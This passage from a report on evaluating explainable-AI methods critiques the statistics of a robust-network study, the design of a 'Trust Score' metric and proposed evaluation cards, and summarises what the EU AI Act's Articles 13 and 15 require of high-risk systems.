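The two networks' clean accuracies differ by 0.3 points. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so an accuracy of 80.5% has a standard error of √(0.805 × 0.195/10,000), or 0.4 points. The difference is smaller than the standard error of either figure, and the random start of each training run adds more uncertainty. The 0.4-point difference under attack is just as inconclusive.

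The paper gives no margins of error for sparsity or output-side instability, but its figures suggest how large they might be. It reports the instability of the smoothed CIFAR-10 network with Integrated Gradients as 4.36 in one table and 4.16 in another. These figures differ by 0.20, while 4.36 is only 0.12 better than the result for plain adversarial training.

A second clue comes from an experiment in which the researchers replaced the Gaussian blur with a plain average over the same three-by-three window. The paper's formula gives the Gaussian a standard deviation of 5.15 pixels for a CIFAR-10 image. A Gaussian that wide is almost flat over such a small window, with weights within 3% of those of a plain average, so the two filters should produce nearly the same network. The filters are also nearly identical on Fashion-MNIST, yet instability with Integrated Gradients there was 8.56 with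 the Gaussian and 10.18 with the plain average. Without smoothing, it was 9.19, which is between the two.

In the paper's main results, the Gaussian version had lower instability than plain adversarial training in all six comparisons. This is some evidence of a benefit, but the comparisons involve only three pairs of networks, each explained in two ways. If chance decided each pair, the same training method would win all three about a quarter of the time, and the Gaussian version would do so an eighth of the time. An evaluator should train each candidate from several random starts and report how much the scores vary.

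### What the ratings can settle

The two robust networks differ most in their ratings. The 65 participants were graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each rated plain-gradient maps from all three networks for 20 images, without knowing which network had produced which map. When they saw the three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed network's map the easiest to understand, 27% chose the adversarially trained network's and 15% the ordinary one's. Some described the adversarially trained network's maps as sharper but missing parts of the object.

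This is good evidence that computer vision students prefer the smoothed maps, but not that the maps help anyone. The second question asked whether the map made participants trust the network's classification. They gave the ordinary network 2.02 out of 5, the adversarially trained one 3.08 and the smoothed one 3.14. On both datasets, the two networks they trusted more were about ten points less accurate on unchanged images, so someone who acted on that trust would rely more on the networks that make more mistakes in ordinary use.

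The automatic scores for the explanations, like those in Kowsar and colleagues' benchmark, leave out the networks' mistakes. The researchers calculated them on 1,000 images that all three networks classified correctly. This ruled out at least 19.5% of the CIFAR-10 test set, the share that the adversarially trained network got wrong. An evaluator could keep the shared set for comparing networks and add a separate set of each network's errors.

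On this evidence, the choice between the ordinary network and a robust one depends mainly on how often attacks occur and how much harm they do. The two robust networks are tied for any use in which decisions matter more than appearance. The next step would be to test whether people notice more errors with one set of maps than with the other.

### How a single score can hide a failure

*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single number, the *Trust Score*, which is a weighted average of an explanation's stability and its faithfulness. The two are weighted equally by default, but the user can change the weights. The researchers tried the score on 253 records about malnutrition in the regions of Madagascar, each with 83 features. They explained six models with SHAP and LIME and scored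 the explanations of 30 test cases.

To measure stability, the researchers rescaled each explanation so that its values added up to 1, made small random changes to the input ten times, and measured how much the new explanations differed from the original. A score of 1 means the explanation did not change. SHAP sometimes gave every feature a value of zero when explaining XGBoost, a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers added a tiny number to every value before rescaling.

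The padding turns 83 zeros into 83 equal shares of 1/83. If the altered inputs also get all zeros, the explanations match exactly and the stability is 1. SHAP's explanations of XGBoost had the highest stability of all the combinations tested, 0.978, although some of these explanations were empty. Ralinirina and colleagues acknowledge that the empty explanations are uninformative. But they found the problem because the calculation failed, and after they fixed the calculation, the problem no longer showed in the stability score.

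Averaging lets high stability make up for low faithfulness. An explanation with a stability of 1.0 and a faithfulness of 0.2 gets a Trust Score of 0.60. One with a stability of 0.70 and a faithfulness of 0.45 gets 0.575, so the first ranks higher even though it reflects the model much less faithfully. The order reverses if stability has a weight below about 45%. Requiring a faithfulness of at least 0.4 would exclude the first explanation whatever the weights.

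An average can also make a balanced candidate impossible to choose. Suppose three candidates have these scores:

| Candidate | Stability | Faithfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |

B is the only candidate that reaches 0.4 on both criteria, and neither A nor C is at least as good as B on both. Yet B can't win under any choice of weights, because either A or C always has a weighted average of at least 0.55. This is another reason to apply minimum levels before calculating any average.

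The Trust Score also has a more basic fault. Its faithfulness part tests what happens to the model's output f(x) when typical values replace the k features that the explanation ranks highest:

$$F_k = 1-\frac{|f(x)-f(x_{\text{without top }k})|}{|f(x)|}$$

The paper adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The formula gives a score near 1 when removing the top features barely changes the prediction, although the paper says such a score means the prediction shifts noticeably. If removing those features leaves an output of 0.9 unchanged, the score is 1, and if the output falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the score is 0.11. An explanation that points to irrelevant features therefore scores higher, so an empty explanation could score well on both halves of the Trust Score.

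The published results match the formula rather than its description, since most of the scores fall as the researchers remove more features. For the neural network, the scores imply that replacing the top three features changed the output by about 16% on average for SHAP and less than 2% for LIME. SHAP had found features that mattered more, but LIME got the higher Trust Score, 0.81 against 0.73. Correcting the faithfulness part so that larger changes in output raise the score puts SHAP ahead, 0.47 to 0.43.

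Readers could not detect this error from the final Trust Scores alone, but they can see it in the separate scores for each number of removed features. A test on a model whose important features are known would have caught it before the audit.

### What to report

*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) proposes a one-page form that researchers would publish with any new metric for explanations. After examining 11 surveys of such metrics, Gipiškis and Kurasova concluded that papers often fail to say which property a metric measures or where its results apply. Researchers would state both on the form, along with the metric's assumptions, the evidence that it works, and whether that evidence comes from software, lay people or experts doing the real task.

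Two of the fields are especially useful for choosing a system. The "Gaming risk" field is for describing how an explanation could score well without being any better. For example, a method could score well on the Trust Score's stability by returning the same values for every input. The "Disagreement handling" field is for stating which metric should take priority when two conflict, and why. In the example card for the deletion test, Gipiškis and Kurasova give deletion priority over insertion when the user needs to know which features the model can't do without, as in a safety audit.

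The card has no field for whether a high or a low score is better, and the mistake in the example shows why it needs one. The example is a warning that a method could get a "high" deletion score by choosing features whose removal produces strange images and makes the model's confidence collapse. A collapse in confidence makes the area under the deletion curve small, which is the better result, so a high score is wrongly presented as good in the example. The Trust Score's description contains a similar mistake.

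These cards describe metrics, so a developer needs another document to describe the system. Lago and colleagues designed a card for this purpose for medical devices. It first describes the explanation method, the software, the intended users and their task, the model, the known failures and the design of any user study. It then gives results for their four checks. The evaluator can check stability, plausibility and faithfulness with existing data. To check usefulness, the evaluator has medical professionals do the task with and without the explanation and checks whether they perform better or work faster with it.

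The card should report how long people take to use an explanation, because a detailed one can slow them down. Lago and colleagues cite a study in which people took 140% longer with a display called a Structured Attention Graph, while ordinary heatmaps added no time. An interactive version of the graph cut the time by 30% and raised accuracy by 30%.

They recommend testing an explanation with professionals only if it has passed the other three checks. The plausibility check is a risky filter, though, because a faithful heatmap will fail it if the network relies on something like a hospital's printed label. Developers who discarded the heatmap would lose evidence that the network is flawed, so they should investigate the model before rejecting an explanation as implausible.

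The framework sets no pass marks. Lago and colleagues say that developers must define and justify them for each application, since some uses need stability most and others faithfulness. Nor does the card ask for the model's accuracy under attack or on data from another hospital. A report on both criteria has to add those results. For the CIFAR-10 networks, it might look like this:

| What to report | Entry for the CIFAR-10 networks |
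|---|---|
| Use and users | None defined, since this is a research benchmark |
| Candidates | Three networks, each with the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients |
| Robustness of the model | Clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD with an ℓ∞ limit; test budget missing |
| Inputs for the explanation scores | 1,000 images that all three networks classify correctly; no mistakes included |
| Stability of the explanation | SSIM after added noise, and ROS; no repeated training runs |
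| Faithfulness | ROAD, where higher is better |
| Usefulness | Not tested; 65 students gave ratings |
| Minimum levels | 80% clean accuracy and 50% under attack |
| Weights | A robust network makes fewer mistakes if attackers alter more than 17% of inputs |
| Choice | Either robust network; the evidence doesn't separate them |

The missing entries matter as much as the numbers because they show that nobody has tested whether the explanations help people, which a column of good scores would tend to obscure. A real report should also give the date the evaluator set the minimum levels, to show that they came before the results.

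### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring, to do some of this reporting. Article 13 covers transparency, and Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Article 13 protects the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank that buys a scoring model. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that state the system's tested accuracy and robustness, the accuracy metrics, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy or robustness. "Where applicable", the instructions must also describe what the system can do to help explain its output.

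Article 13 of the EU AI Act doesn't prescribe an explanation method or a test of whether explanations are faithful, stable or useful. A provider could supply SHAP values and describe how to read them without testing whether they help loan officers with a task. A different part of the Act requires a bank to explain its decision to a refused applicant, so instructions that satisfy Article 13 may still leave the bank without an explanation it can give the applicant.

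According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout their life. The provider must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Inputs designed to fool the model come under cybersecurity, and the provider must take measures against them where appropriate. A provider may therefore need results for natural noise under robustness and results for attacks under cybersecurity.

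Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no perturbation budget or minimum accuracy, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions, which earlier research had largely neglected.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which were due to take effect in August 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists individually, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

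Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), the regulation that changed the dates, acknowledges that the wait for standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one standard for the Act, on quality management. Until they publish one that covers robustness or transparency, a provider has to choose its own tests and minimum levels and be ready to justify them to a regulator.
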